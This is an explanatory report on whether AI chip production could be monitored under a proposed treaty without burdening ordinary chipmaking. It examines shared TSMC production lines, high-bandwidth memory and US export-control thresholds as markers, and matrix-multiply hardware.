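# Telling AI chips from ordinary chips: whether AI chip production can be monitored without burdening other chipmaking

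## How AI chips and phone chips come off the same production lines

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor whose main job is to train or run AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) and the TPUs (tensor processing units) that Google designs for its own data centres. Like the processors in phones, laptops, cars and game consoles, AI chips are logic chips, which compute rather than store data.

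Training a leading AI model takes thousands of AI chips, and only a few companies can make them. Most proposals for an international limit on AI development therefore start with the hardware. If inspectors know where each new AI chip goes, they can later check what its owner does with it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight such proposals and found that six included plans to track chip production. Tracking has to begin at the factory, and the factories that make AI chips also make processors for phones and PCs.

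Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that works on the dangers of superhuman AI, set out a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). In the notes to Article VI, they argue that monitoring AI chip production would burden other chipmaking only slightly, because AI chips are easy to tell from the rest. The more production steps the two kinds of chip share, the more this argument depends on being able to tell them apart.

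### From design file to wafer

This section uses two chips as its example, Nvidia's Rubin and Apple's A19 Pro. Rubin is a data-centre GPU that was moving into mass production in April 2026, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026). The A19 Pro is the processor in the iPhone 17 Pro, which has been on sale since September 2025. Neither Nvidia nor Apple runs a factory for these chips. Both send their designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others.

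AI chips and phone chips both begin as design files, which describe billions of transistors and the wiring between them, layer by layer. Tape-out is when the design company hands the finished file to the foundry. Nvidia's chief financial officer told investors that Rubin had taped out and was "in fab", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*. The foundry has the chip's complete design from tape-out onward, so this is the earliest point at which anyone outside the design company could normally classify the chip.

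The file is then used to make masks, which are plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. An advanced chip needs dozens of them. The masks are specific to one design, but nearly everything else on the line is shared between customers.

A wafer is a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. A lithography machine projects the pattern of a mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines etch the pattern into the surface, add new material and polish it flat. The wafer then goes back for the next layer, and completing all the layers takes months. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which draws very small features with light of a very short wavelength.

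Transistor density depends on the process node, a generation of manufacturing technology with a name such as "5-nanometre". Rubin and the A19 Pro both use N3P, a version of TSMC's 3-nanometre node. TechSpot's *Next-gen Nvidia Rubin prototypes begin testing with leap to chiplet design* reports this for Rubin, and TechInsights' *Apple A19 Pro SoC (TSMC N3P) Floorplan Analysis* (2025) reports it for an A19 Pro that analysts removed from an iPhone. The same lithography machine could expose wafers of phone processors and wafers of GPU dies on the same day.

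The overlap has grown. In 2025 Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell, was made on variants of TSMC's 5-nanometre technology, while Apple and the phone-chip designer MediaTek were already on 3-nanometre, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*. An inspector who knew only the node would have had at least a weak hint about what was on the wafer, but that hint is mostly gone now that Rubin is made on N3P, a 3-nanometre node.

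TSMC's accounts give a rough idea of how much ordinary production is at stake. TSMC (2026) put high-performance computing at 66% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and smartphones at 22%. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results as skyrocketing AI and HPC demand* points out that the high-performance computing category also includes entry-level PC processors and game-console chips. AI chips therefore bring in at most two thirds of TSMC's revenue, and at least one third comes from ordinary chips, such as those for phones, cars and household devices.

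On a finished wafer, Nvidia's data-centre chips are visibly larger than phone chips. A wafer carries many copies of the same die, the single piece of silicon that will become a chip or part of one. Today's lithography machines can expose a field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, and Nvidia designs its data-centre dies close to that limit. A phone processor is roughly 100 square millimetres. A wafer has room for about 60 of the large dies or more than 600 of the small ones. Size alone doesn't identify an AI chip, though, because some server processors and network switch chips are also very large.

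Next, needle-like probes test each die, and a saw or laser cuts the wafer apart. AI chips and phone chips also go through these steps on much the same kinds of equipment.

### Where the two chips part

AI chips and phone chips go through different processes at packaging, the step that joins dies, and any memory stacks, into a finished chip. The A19 Pro is one small die in a thin package, with ordinary low-power phone memory close by. Rubin combines large GPU dies with several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), each a pile of memory dies joined to the processor by thousands of short wires. TSMC joins these using a technique called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), which sets the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a shared base full of fine wiring.

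TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on an October 2026 earnings call that the company was mass-producing these packages at five times the size of the lithography field, and that he thought no other company could yet do so. Five fields come to about 4,300 square millimetres, a square with sides of six and a half centimetres, which is easy to tell from a phone processor. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the call, adds that versions nine and fourteen times the field are in development.

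After a final test, the A19 Pro goes to a phone assembler. Rubin goes onto a board, then into a server and a rack with heavy-duty power, cooling and networking. By this stage the two products differ greatly in price and in where they can run.

HBM, the memory used in AI chips, is a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers, and its makers can move capacity between HBM and other DRAM. In 2026, the Korean memory company SK hynix switched part of its HBM capacity to server memory and LPDDR5, a low-power type common in phones, after its newest HBM ran into trouble with customer approval, according to the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, cited in 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. HBM also depends on logic production. According to TrendForce, Samsung's foundry was making the logic dies for Samsung's own HBM4 stacks in late 2025. Monitoring HBM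 from its first wafer would therefore mean watching lines that also make phone memory, as well as some logic lines.

A monitoring system can start at packaging or at the wafer, and both have drawbacks. At packaging, inspectors see few phone chips and can recognise an AI chip easily, but a cheating manufacturer could already have sent GPU dies to a secret packaging plant. Starting at the wafer closes that gap, but inspectors then have to monitor the whole shared production line. Scher and colleagues choose the wafer. Under their Article VI, monitoring starts with fabrication and covers HBM, logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly.

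### How few firms control each step

Such a plan is conceivable because so few companies are involved. One firm, ASML of the Netherlands, makes all the EUV machines. Each is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

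TSMC had a record 72.5% of the world wafer foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026) lists the runners-up in the same ranking. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives estimated HBM revenue shares for the same quarter, which add up to 101%, presumably because of rounding. Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to TSMC's CoWoS packaging at comparable scale or yield.

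| Step | Who controls it | Ordinary products from the same firms or machines |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, the only maker | Advanced phone, PC and server processors |
| Foundry production, all nodes (Q2 2026) | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Phone, PC, console and car chips |
| High-bandwidth memory (Q2 2026, by revenue) | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Memory for phones, PCs and servers |
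| Advanced packaging for AI chips | TSMC, with no rival at its scale | Some server and network processors |

The foundry figure covers chips of every kind and age. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the advanced logic dies in AI chips at around 90%. TSMC does have competitors at the leading edge. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But those were a laptop processor and a phone processor, not AI accelerators.

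An inspectorate for AI chip production would deal with one company, TSMC, but it would need people at a growing number of sites in more than one country. In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that most AI chips came from TSMC's 5-nanometre node, which probably only two or three plants supported. Since then, Nvidia has moved its newest GPU to 3-nanometre, and TSMC is adding to that capacity as fast as it can. 张 reports that the company has nearly 25 construction projects under way worldwide, including an extra 3-nanometre plant in Tainan, due to start volume production in the first half of 2028. Its second plant in Arizona should start in the third quarter of 2027.

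China is building its own chip supply chain, largely because of foreign export controls. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes sweeping US controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment sold to China, and Dutch export rules have kept ASML's EUV machines out of the country. China's largest foundry, SMIC, uses older lithography machines. It makes both AI processors and phone processors for Huawei, the same overlap as at TSMC. SMIC's revenue grew by 20% in the second quarter of 2026, mostly for reasons other than AI accelerators. 蘇 attributes the growth to early orders for PCs and laptops, supporting chips for AI and server networking, and a shortage of memory.

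The Chinese maker CXMT took 9% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). CXMT does not appear among the HBM shares above, which suggests that its HBM sales were still very small or that the estimates leave them out. Scher and colleagues acknowledge China's "emerging domestic supply chain" and still consider monitoring feasible. Their draft makes China one of the coalition's two leading members, so inspectors would have access there by agreement. If China did not sign, the concentration of production at TSMC would be a good deal less useful for monitoring.

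Concentration makes inspection easier, but it also leaves other chip customers with few alternative suppliers. A phone company that disliked having inspectors around its unreleased processor could not easily take the order elsewhere. It would also still buy its memory from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, the three HBM makers, which took 88% of all DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If monitoring slowed production at TSMC even slightly, it would affect most of the advanced chip industry.

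### The claim that spillover would be small

Spillover here means any burden that monitoring AI chips places on making or selling other chips. Scher and colleagues concede that some of the same processes produce smartphone chips, but they say the chips themselves are "easily differentiated". They name two markers, or measurable features that help decide whether a chip is an AI chip: a large capacity of HBM and specialised matrix-multiply hardware. This hardware consists of circuits that carry out many multiply-and-add operations at once, which is most of what a neural network needs. They also mention "other factors" but don't list them. The website for the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies makes the same case to general readers and predicts "few spillover effects".

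The claim is plainly true for Rubin and the A19 Pro, because Rubin has stacks of HBM and the A19 Pro has none. But three remarks in the same document narrow it.

Scher and colleagues say the markers work "as a snapshot", because chip design would change over time. Their treaty would slow some of that change, since Article VIII restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips. It would not stop phone and PC processors from gaining more of the same features, although Scher and colleagues suggest that research into consumer hardware capable of efficient AI training might also need restricting.

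They also discuss precedents, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors wait at the gate of a former missile factory and weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Chips are harder to monitor, they write, because it is difficult to discern a chip's function and capabilities from its "outward characteristics". They leave the monitoring methods and the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex that does not yet exist.

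According to the notes to Article II, on definitions, no "bright line" separates AI chips from other chips. The rule for which groups of chips need monitoring in use is based on their total computing capacity instead of that distinction.

"Easily differentiated" and "no bright line" can both be true, because typical AI chips and typical phone chips are very different but some products fall in between. Telling them apart may also be easy for an engineer with the design file or an opened package, but hard for an inspector who sees only sealed boxes leaving a loading dock. The claim in Article VI therefore depends on how many chips fall in the middle and how much access inspectors get, neither of which is spelled out. The more access they need, the less convincing it is to call the spillover small, because access to a shared factory burdens the other customers.

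### Three ways to burden an ordinary chip

Any marker can produce false alarms, where the test classes an ordinary chip as an AI chip, and misses, where it classes an AI chip as ordinary. Moving the threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Lowering a memory threshold, for example, catches more disguised AI chips but also flags more ordinary ones.

Even a low rate of false alarms would affect many phones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, while phone makers sell roughly a billion phones every year. If a test wrongly flagged 1% of phone processors, it would flag ten million a year, about half the number of those AI chips. In practice, mistakes would be concentrated in particular designs, because every copy of a design is alike. Inspectors therefore have far fewer designs to judge than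 chips, but each mistake affects every chip of that design. One wrong decision about the A19 Pro would flag tens of millions of iPhones, and one about Rubin would let a whole generation of Nvidia GPUs through.

The most obvious form of spillover is a false alarm, in which a rule catches an ordinary chip by mistake and its maker has to apply for a licence, argue for an exemption or redesign the product. A likely example is the October 2023 version of the US export controls, which, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) notes, required permission to export certain consumer GPUs. CNAS counts this among the added burdens on American firms. It was a false alarm only if the drafters did not mean to cover those GPUs.

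Even a perfect marker for AI chips would not remove the burden of inspecting non-AI production. Article VI covers facilities that are producing "or potentially producing" AI chips, which includes any plant that runs N3P. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes on-site inspections to verify, for example, that a plant manufactures only authorised designs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that key parts of the supply chain register their production facilities with a central verifier. To confirm that a wafer carries only phone processors, someone has to examine the processors or their design files, which Apple and its competitors guard closely. Scher and colleagues accept that even under a complete ban on new AI chips, inspectors would still have to make sure that plants were producing only non-AI chips.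 If everyone complied with the ban, all the newly made chips they inspected would be non-AI chips.

Finally, a government can deliberately restrict chips it knows are ordinary. The draft treaty also does this, by limiting sales of advanced non-AI chips to countries outside the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten found such a rule in only one of the eight proposals they examined, the one by Scher and colleagues. Better markers would not exempt these chips, because the rule applies to chips correctly identified as non-AI.

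## Identifying AI chips by their memory

Scher and colleagues name two markers of AI chips, and a large capacity of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the easier one to see. Anyone who opens an AI chip's package can count the memory stacks beside the processor without knowing what the processor does.

### How manufacturers build the stacks

In a PC the DRAM chips sit a few centimetres from the processor, and data travels between them over a fairly small number of wires on the circuit board. Engineers can make memory faster by speeding up each wire or adding more wires. HBM gets most of its speed from having more wires.

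The memory maker etches tiny holes through each DRAM die and fills them with metal. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, carry signals from one die to the next, so the maker can stack as many as 16 dies. A logic die at the bottom of the stack manages data transfer with the processor. During packaging, the packager mounts the finished stack alongside the processor on the interposer, the shared base of a CoWoS package. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), the American chip designer AMD began the work that led to HBM in the mid-2000s, and SK hynix produced the first HBM chip in December 2013.

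An interposer has room for far more wires than a circuit board. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists 1,024 pins for each stack in every generation of HBM up to HBM3E, and 2,048 in HBM4, which arrived in 2026. A standard PC memory module has 64 data wires. A stack's bandwidth is its number of pins multiplied by the speed of each pin. In HBM3, the generation in Nvidia's H100, each pin carries up to 6.4 gigabits per second, so a stack can deliver 1,024 × 6.4 ÷ 8, or 819 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

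HBM differs from other memory much more in bandwidth than in capacity. By Ma and Patterson's rough figures, a 48 GB stack of HBM4 delivers 1,638 GB/s, while a 16 GB module of LPDDR5 phone memory delivers 51 GB/s. The stack holds three times as much data but moves 32 times as much per second. A 64 GB module of DDR5, the ordinary PC type, holds more than the HBM stack but is no faster than the phone module.

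The HBM4 stack also draws about 40 watts, compared with 3 for the phone module. The stack moves more data per watt, but no phone could power or cool a 40-watt part, and Ma and Patterson call HBM infeasible in mobile devices.

Graphics memory, or GDDR, falls between ordinary memory and HBM. A gaming card has a ring of separate GDDR chips on the circuit board around the GPU, each with a small number of very fast wires. An inspector can see those chips, or the memory modules in a laptop, without opening a chip package. HBM sits inside the package with the processor, so an inspector has to open or x-ray the package to see it.

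HBM is expensive, and until 2026 the price gap between it and ordinary memory was widening. Ma and Patterson found that a gigabyte of HBM cost 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, while the price of a gigabyte of DDR4, an older PC type, fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. All memory prices then surged in 2026, though they expect the two trends to diverge again in the long run. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. At that price, few companies will put HBM in a product that doesn't need the bandwidth, which should keep false alarms rare. They do still happen with chips such as AMD's Fiji, a 2015 gaming GPU that was the first product with HBM.

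### Why large models need fast memory

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chip processes all the tokens in a user's prompt together, so it can read each weight from memory once and use it many times. It then produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, it must read the weights again. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) estimates that this second phase involves only about two arithmetic operations for each byte of weights.

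An H100 can perform nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so it could do about 590 operations for every byte it reads. Writing an answer for a single user takes only two operations per byte, which leaves more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Slower memory would leave even more of it idle.

Data-centre operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each of them. But the chip also has to read a separate store of intermediate results for each conversation, called the key-value cache, which grows with the length of the text. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), this cache can be about as large as the model itself, and reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, spend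 even more of their time in the phase where memory is the bottleneck.

Ma and Patterson compare training to processing a prompt, since the chip handles many tokens together and arithmetic is often the limit. The technical case for HBM is therefore strongest for running models, which is a problem for a treaty meant mainly to prevent large-scale training. In practice this matters less, because training also has to keep much more than the weights in memory, and AI Frontiers reports that every major AI chip maker uses HBM. A developer who tried to train a leading model without HBM would give up nearly all the hardware designed for the job.

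### One model on an H100 and on a phone

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, or one byte. The weights then take up 70 GB. If the chip serves one request and memory is the only limit, the time for each token is

t = (W + K) ÷ B

where W is the size of the weights, K is the size of the key-value cache and B is the memory bandwidth. With a short conversation, K is small enough to ignore.

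For an H100, B is 3,350 GB/s. Each token takes 70 ÷ 3,350 seconds, or about 0.021 seconds, which allows 48 tokens per second. On a phone with the LPDDR5 module above, each token would take 70 ÷ 51 seconds, or nearly 1.4 seconds. A 500-token answer would take about ten seconds on the H100 and more than eleven minutes on the phone.

Even that comparison overstates the phone's performance, because the model doesn't fit in the phone's memory. The H100 has 80 GB of memory, enough for the weights and a modest cache. The phone has 16 GB, so it would have to read at least 54 GB from storage for every token. At 4 GB/s, the reading speed Ma and Patterson give for a flash card, that would add more than 13 seconds per token. Phones can run much smaller models at a useful speed, so the ability to run some AI model doesn't distinguish AI chips from phone chips.

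The figure for the H100 is an upper bound. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured four Nvidia GPUs running models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for one user at a time. The H100 reached only 27% of its rated bandwidth, while the L4, a much slower data-centre card, reached about 81%. At 27%, the H100 in the example would generate 13 tokens per second. A larger model moves more data at each step, so the H100 may well come closer to its rated bandwidth when running one. Still, rated bandwidth can overstate how much faster an AI chip is in use, and a rule based on specifications would have the same error.

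### Memory in current products

The table lists the memory of several AI chips and consumer products. The figures for the H200 and the MI325X come from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, and the figure for the H20 comes from Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. The figures for the phone and the ordinary laptop are based on Ma and Patterson's memory modules, with one module in the phone and two in the laptop. The rest are the makers' published specifications.

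| Product | Type of memory | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin, AI chip | HBM4 | 288 | 22,000 |
| AMD MI325X, AI chip | HBM3E | 256 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia H200, AI chip | HBM3E | 141 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia H20, AI chip | HBM3 | 96 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100, AI chip | HBM3 | 80 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090, gaming card | GDDR7 | 32 | 1,792 |
| Apple M4 Max, laptop processor | LPDDR5X | up to 128 | 546 |
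| Nvidia L4, data-centre card | GDDR6 | 24 | 300 |
| Laptop with two PC modules | DDR5 | 128 | 102 |
| Phone with one module | LPDDR5 | 16 | 51 |

### Measuring the processor's memory or the stack itself

A rule can apply to processors based on the memory attached to them, or to memory stacks as products in their own right. US export controls, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, do both.

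The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has the clearest definition of the memory attached to a processor. Under this rule, the bureau considers applications to sell AI chips to China case by case if the chip is below a limit on computing speed and has a "total DRAM bandwidth" under 6,500 GB/s. The total includes HBM inside the package and GDDR chips on the circuit board, so a designer can't lower it by moving memory out of the package. Applicants must also declare how much DRAM the package contains, though the rule doesn't limit the amount. An independent American laboratory must confirm the figures before export, but it may test a sample from each batch instead of every chip.

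The 6,500 GB/s limit is meant to separate the most powerful AI chips from lesser ones. It allows the H200 and the MI325X to be reviewed but excludes Rubin. A treaty could use the same measure, with a much lower limit, to separate AI chips from ordinary ones.

Memory bandwidth can also identify an AI chip that looks weak by other measures. Nvidia had cut the H20's computing power to comply with earlier export rules, but the chip has more memory bandwidth than an H100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* reports that in April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its bandwidth for connections to other chips, or a combination of the two.

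A government can restrict HBM stacks before they are joined to a processor, because memory makers ship them to packaging plants as a separate product. Rules about attached memory apply only after that step. Restricting the stacks would make a secret packaging plant harder to run, because it would need HBM as well as GPU dies.

### The US control on HBM stacks

The United States began to control the stacks themselves in December 2024, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule added HBM to the list of controlled goods as entry 3A090.c. Sellers now need a licence to send it to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The entry covers any memory for which

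memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ area (mm²)

is greater than 2. The area is that of the stack or, if the stack has its own package, that of the package. The definition covers any DRAM above the limit, whether or not it follows the industry's official HBM standards, so a manufacturer can't avoid the control with a design of its own.

The bureau chose density because a limit on bandwidth alone would be easy to get around. If the rule covered only stacks above, say, 500 GB/s, a chip designer could replace one 800 GB/s stack with two 400 GB/s stacks, each half the area. The smaller stacks would have the same density as the original, so splitting a stack this way wouldn't avoid a density limit.

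The limit separates HBM from ordinary memory by a wide margin. An HBM3 stack with a bandwidth of 819 GB/s would have to cover more than 400 square millimetres, about the area of four phone processors, to fall below the limit. Phone memory with a bandwidth of 51 GB/s would have to fit into a square about five millimetres across to exceed it. The RTX 5090's 16 memory chips, at 112 GB/s each, would exceed it only if each chip were smaller than 56 square millimetres, about a third of its actual size. According to the bureau, all HBM in production when the rule came out exceeded the limit.

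A licence exception covers HBM below a second figure, 3.3. It lets American and allied companies send this memory to packaging plants in China without a licence if they meet conditions that include accounting for the stacks. CSIS says the country-wide control begins at 3.3, but in the text of the rule it begins at 2. Officials told CSIS that they meant to let China keep buying HBM2, a generation from 2016, subject to strict checks on its use.

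The control doesn't apply to HBM in a package with a processor, provided processing is the package's "dominant function". The bureau regulates such chips under its rules on computing speed instead. It does control HBM attached only to an interface die, which passes data in and out of the memory. The exemption prevents the government from regulating the same AI chip twice, but it created a loophole. AI Frontiers describes reports that several Taiwanese companies loosely attached Samsung HBM to very simple processors in late 2024 and early 2025, so that buyers in China could remove the memory and use it elsewhere. The processors were presumably too slow to fall under the rules on computing speed. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes this trade has since stopped.

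The formula uses the area of the package, so a seller could lower the calculated density by putting a stack in an oversized package. Taken literally, the rule would not cover an HBM3 stack in a package measuring 21 by 21 millimetres, which would have a density of about 1.9. The buyer would then have to remove the stack intact. An inspectorate could close this loophole by always using the area of the stack.

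No test of new memory can detect stacks a buyer has already stored. Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly bought 7 million Samsung HBM stacks in the month before the control took effect, on top of 6 million that Huawei and Baidu had acquired earlier. AI Frontiers estimates that these are enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chips, which use eight stacks each.

### Counting the vertical connections

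In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a test that can be applied to a single memory die. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) extends the definition of advanced DRAM to dies with "more than 3000 through-silicon vias". The other two criteria are memory cell size and storage density, and the law firm Cleary notes that a die only has to meet one of the three.

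The new test, which is not part of entry 3A090.c, helps determine which factories count as producers of advanced memory. American companies and citizens need a licence to supply or assist those factories. Under the same rule, foundries and packaging companies must also check whether a finished chip contains HBM, along with its transistor count.

For a monitoring treaty, the via count could be more useful than the bandwidth formula. Nobody can calculate a stack's bandwidth density until its design is complete, but the vias are visible in the layout of each die and on the wafer. Ordinary phone DRAM doesn't need thousands of vias, because wires at the edges of the dies can carry its much smaller flow of data. At a plant that makes both, an inspector could therefore pick out the HBM wafers and leave the phone memory alone.

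### Capacity or bandwidth

Memory capacity alone doesn't reliably distinguish AI chips from ordinary chips. An ordinary laptop in the table has 128 GB of memory, more than an H100 or an H20. A limit of 64 GB would flag that laptop, while a limit of 150 GB would miss the H100, the H20 and the H200. Chips with little memory can also be useful for AI. Ma and Patterson point out that large models already have to run on several chips, so a developer can make up for small memories by buying more chips.

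Bandwidth separates the AI chips in the table from the consumer products much better. A limit of 2,500 GB/s would separate every AI chip with HBM from every consumer product. It would miss the L4, which Nvidia sells for running AI models and processing video in data centres, because the L4 has less memory bandwidth than Apple's laptop processor.

Any fixed limit on bandwidth would also go out of date. Nvidia's V100, a leading AI chip of 2017, had four stacks of HBM2. By Ma and Patterson's figures, these could deliver at most 1,228 GB/s, about two thirds of the bandwidth of the RTX 5090 gaming card. A limit low enough to catch the V100 would therefore also flag the RTX 5090. If regulators raise the limit to keep up with gaming cards, more old AI chips will fall below it.

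Capacity and bandwidth could also become less closely linked. Many recent models are divided into parts called experts and use only a few for each token, so they need room for all their weights but read only a fraction of them at each step. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* argues for a chip to suit smaller buyers, with more memory, less computing power and deliberately lower bandwidth. Such a chip might fall below a bandwidth limit but could still exceed a capacity limit.

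Scher and colleagues require a large capacity of HBM, which combines the capacity and bandwidth measures because HBM has high bandwidth by design. A laptop with 128 GB of DDR5 therefore doesn't count, while an H100 with 80 GB of HBM does. HBM is also easier to distinguish from ordinary memory, if it is defined by density, than a fast processor is from a slow one. This marker misclassifies only one product in the table, the L4.

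Identifying AI chips by their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would produce false alarms when products with other purposes contain HBM. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected some of these, and in its 2024 rule it made an allowance for HBM that ends up in consumer electronics of no concern for advanced AI. An inspector has to examine the processor to tell such a product from an AI chip.

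## Identifying AI chips by their matrix-multiply hardware

The other marker that Scher and colleagues name is specialised matrix-multiply hardware. It's harder to see than a memory stack because it is a pattern of circuits on the processor die. It's also far more common, since phones and PCs now have some of the same circuits.

### Why neural networks need matrix multiplication

A neural network passes lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of its inputs, and the weights are the model's parameters. Suppose a tiny layer has two inputs, 1 and 2, and two outputs. If the weights for the first output are 5 and 7, that output is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. If the weights for the second are 6 and 8, it is 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22.

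The weights form a grid, or matrix, with the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) and a column for each output. When the chip handles several tokens together, their lists form the rows of an input matrix. If a second token has the numbers 3 and 4, the input matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Multiplying the input matrix by the weight matrix gives the outputs for both tokens, (19, 22) and (43, 50).

A layer does other work, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, but this takes only a few operations per output, while the weighted sum takes thousands. A layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has 67 million weights, so processing each token takes 67 million multiplications and about as many additions. Training takes more matrix multiplication to work out how each weight should change.

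A general-purpose processor core uses much of its time and energy to fetch instructions and move numbers around. Matrix multiplication repeats the same steps in an order known beforehand, so a designer can leave out most of the hardware for those tasks and fill the space with circuits that multiply and add.

### How a grid of cells multiplies two matrices

One way to arrange these circuits is a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that each store a weight. At every tick of the chip's clock, each cell multiplies an incoming number by its weight, adds the result to a running total, and passes the incoming number and the new total to its neighbours.

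A two-by-two grid of cells is enough for the matrices above. The chip first loads one weight into each cell, where it stays. The inputs enter from the left and move one cell to the right per tick, while the running totals move down. The bottom row starts one tick late so each input arrives at the same time as the matching total from above.

| Tick | Top left (weight 5) | Top right (weight 6) | Bottom left (weight 7) | Bottom right (weight 8) |
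|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 | |
| 3 | | 3 × 6 = 18 | 15 + 4 × 7 = 43 | 6 + 2 × 8 = 22 |
| 4 | | | | 18 + 4 × 8 = 50 |

The four finished outputs leave from the bottom row. The chip fetched each input once but used it in two cells. A 256-by-256 grid would use each input 256 times, and a steady stream of inputs would keep all 65,536 cells busy.

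### TPU arrays and tensor cores

Google's TPUs have a few very large matrix units, each a systolic array, according to StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*. A compiler, the software that translates a program for the chip, plans the flow of data in advance, while a GPU has thousands of small cores and assigns work to them as it runs. The TPU's array grew from 128 by 128 cells to 256 by 256 in Trillium, the late-2024 TPU, quadrupling the multiply-and-add operations per clock cycle, according to Google's *TPU history report*.

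Nvidia calls its matrix units tensor cores and spreads them across the GPU, next to the circuits for general calculation. The H100 has 528 tensor cores, each of which can do 512 multiply-and-add operations on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle. Together they do about 270,000 per cycle, roughly as many as four of Google's larger arrays. Small units waste less capacity when matrices are small or awkwardly shaped, while large arrays need to move less data. A marker that required one big, uniform grid would identify a TPU but could miss an H100.

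Small matrix units are also standard in consumer products. Apple put its first neural engine, a block of circuits for running neural networks, into an iPhone in 2017. Its A19 Pro chip has a 16-core neural engine and matrix units in each core of its graphics processor. Phones use this hardware to recognise faces, improve photos and take dictation. Microsoft requires a neural processor capable of 40 trillion operations per second in any PC sold under its Copilot+ label. A rule that flagged every chip with matrix units would flag chips in almost every new phone, so a useful rule has to depend on how much matrix hardware a chip has.

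### Total processing performance

US export controls measure it by total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security defines this as

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length)

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition. The formula begins with a 2 because data sheets usually count these as two operations. A speed taken from a data sheet already includes that factor. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied or, if they differ, in the longer one. Matrix units typically run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, and multiplying by the bit length cancels this out.

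An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. With 8-bit numbers its speed doubles and its TPP stays practically the same. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest value counts.

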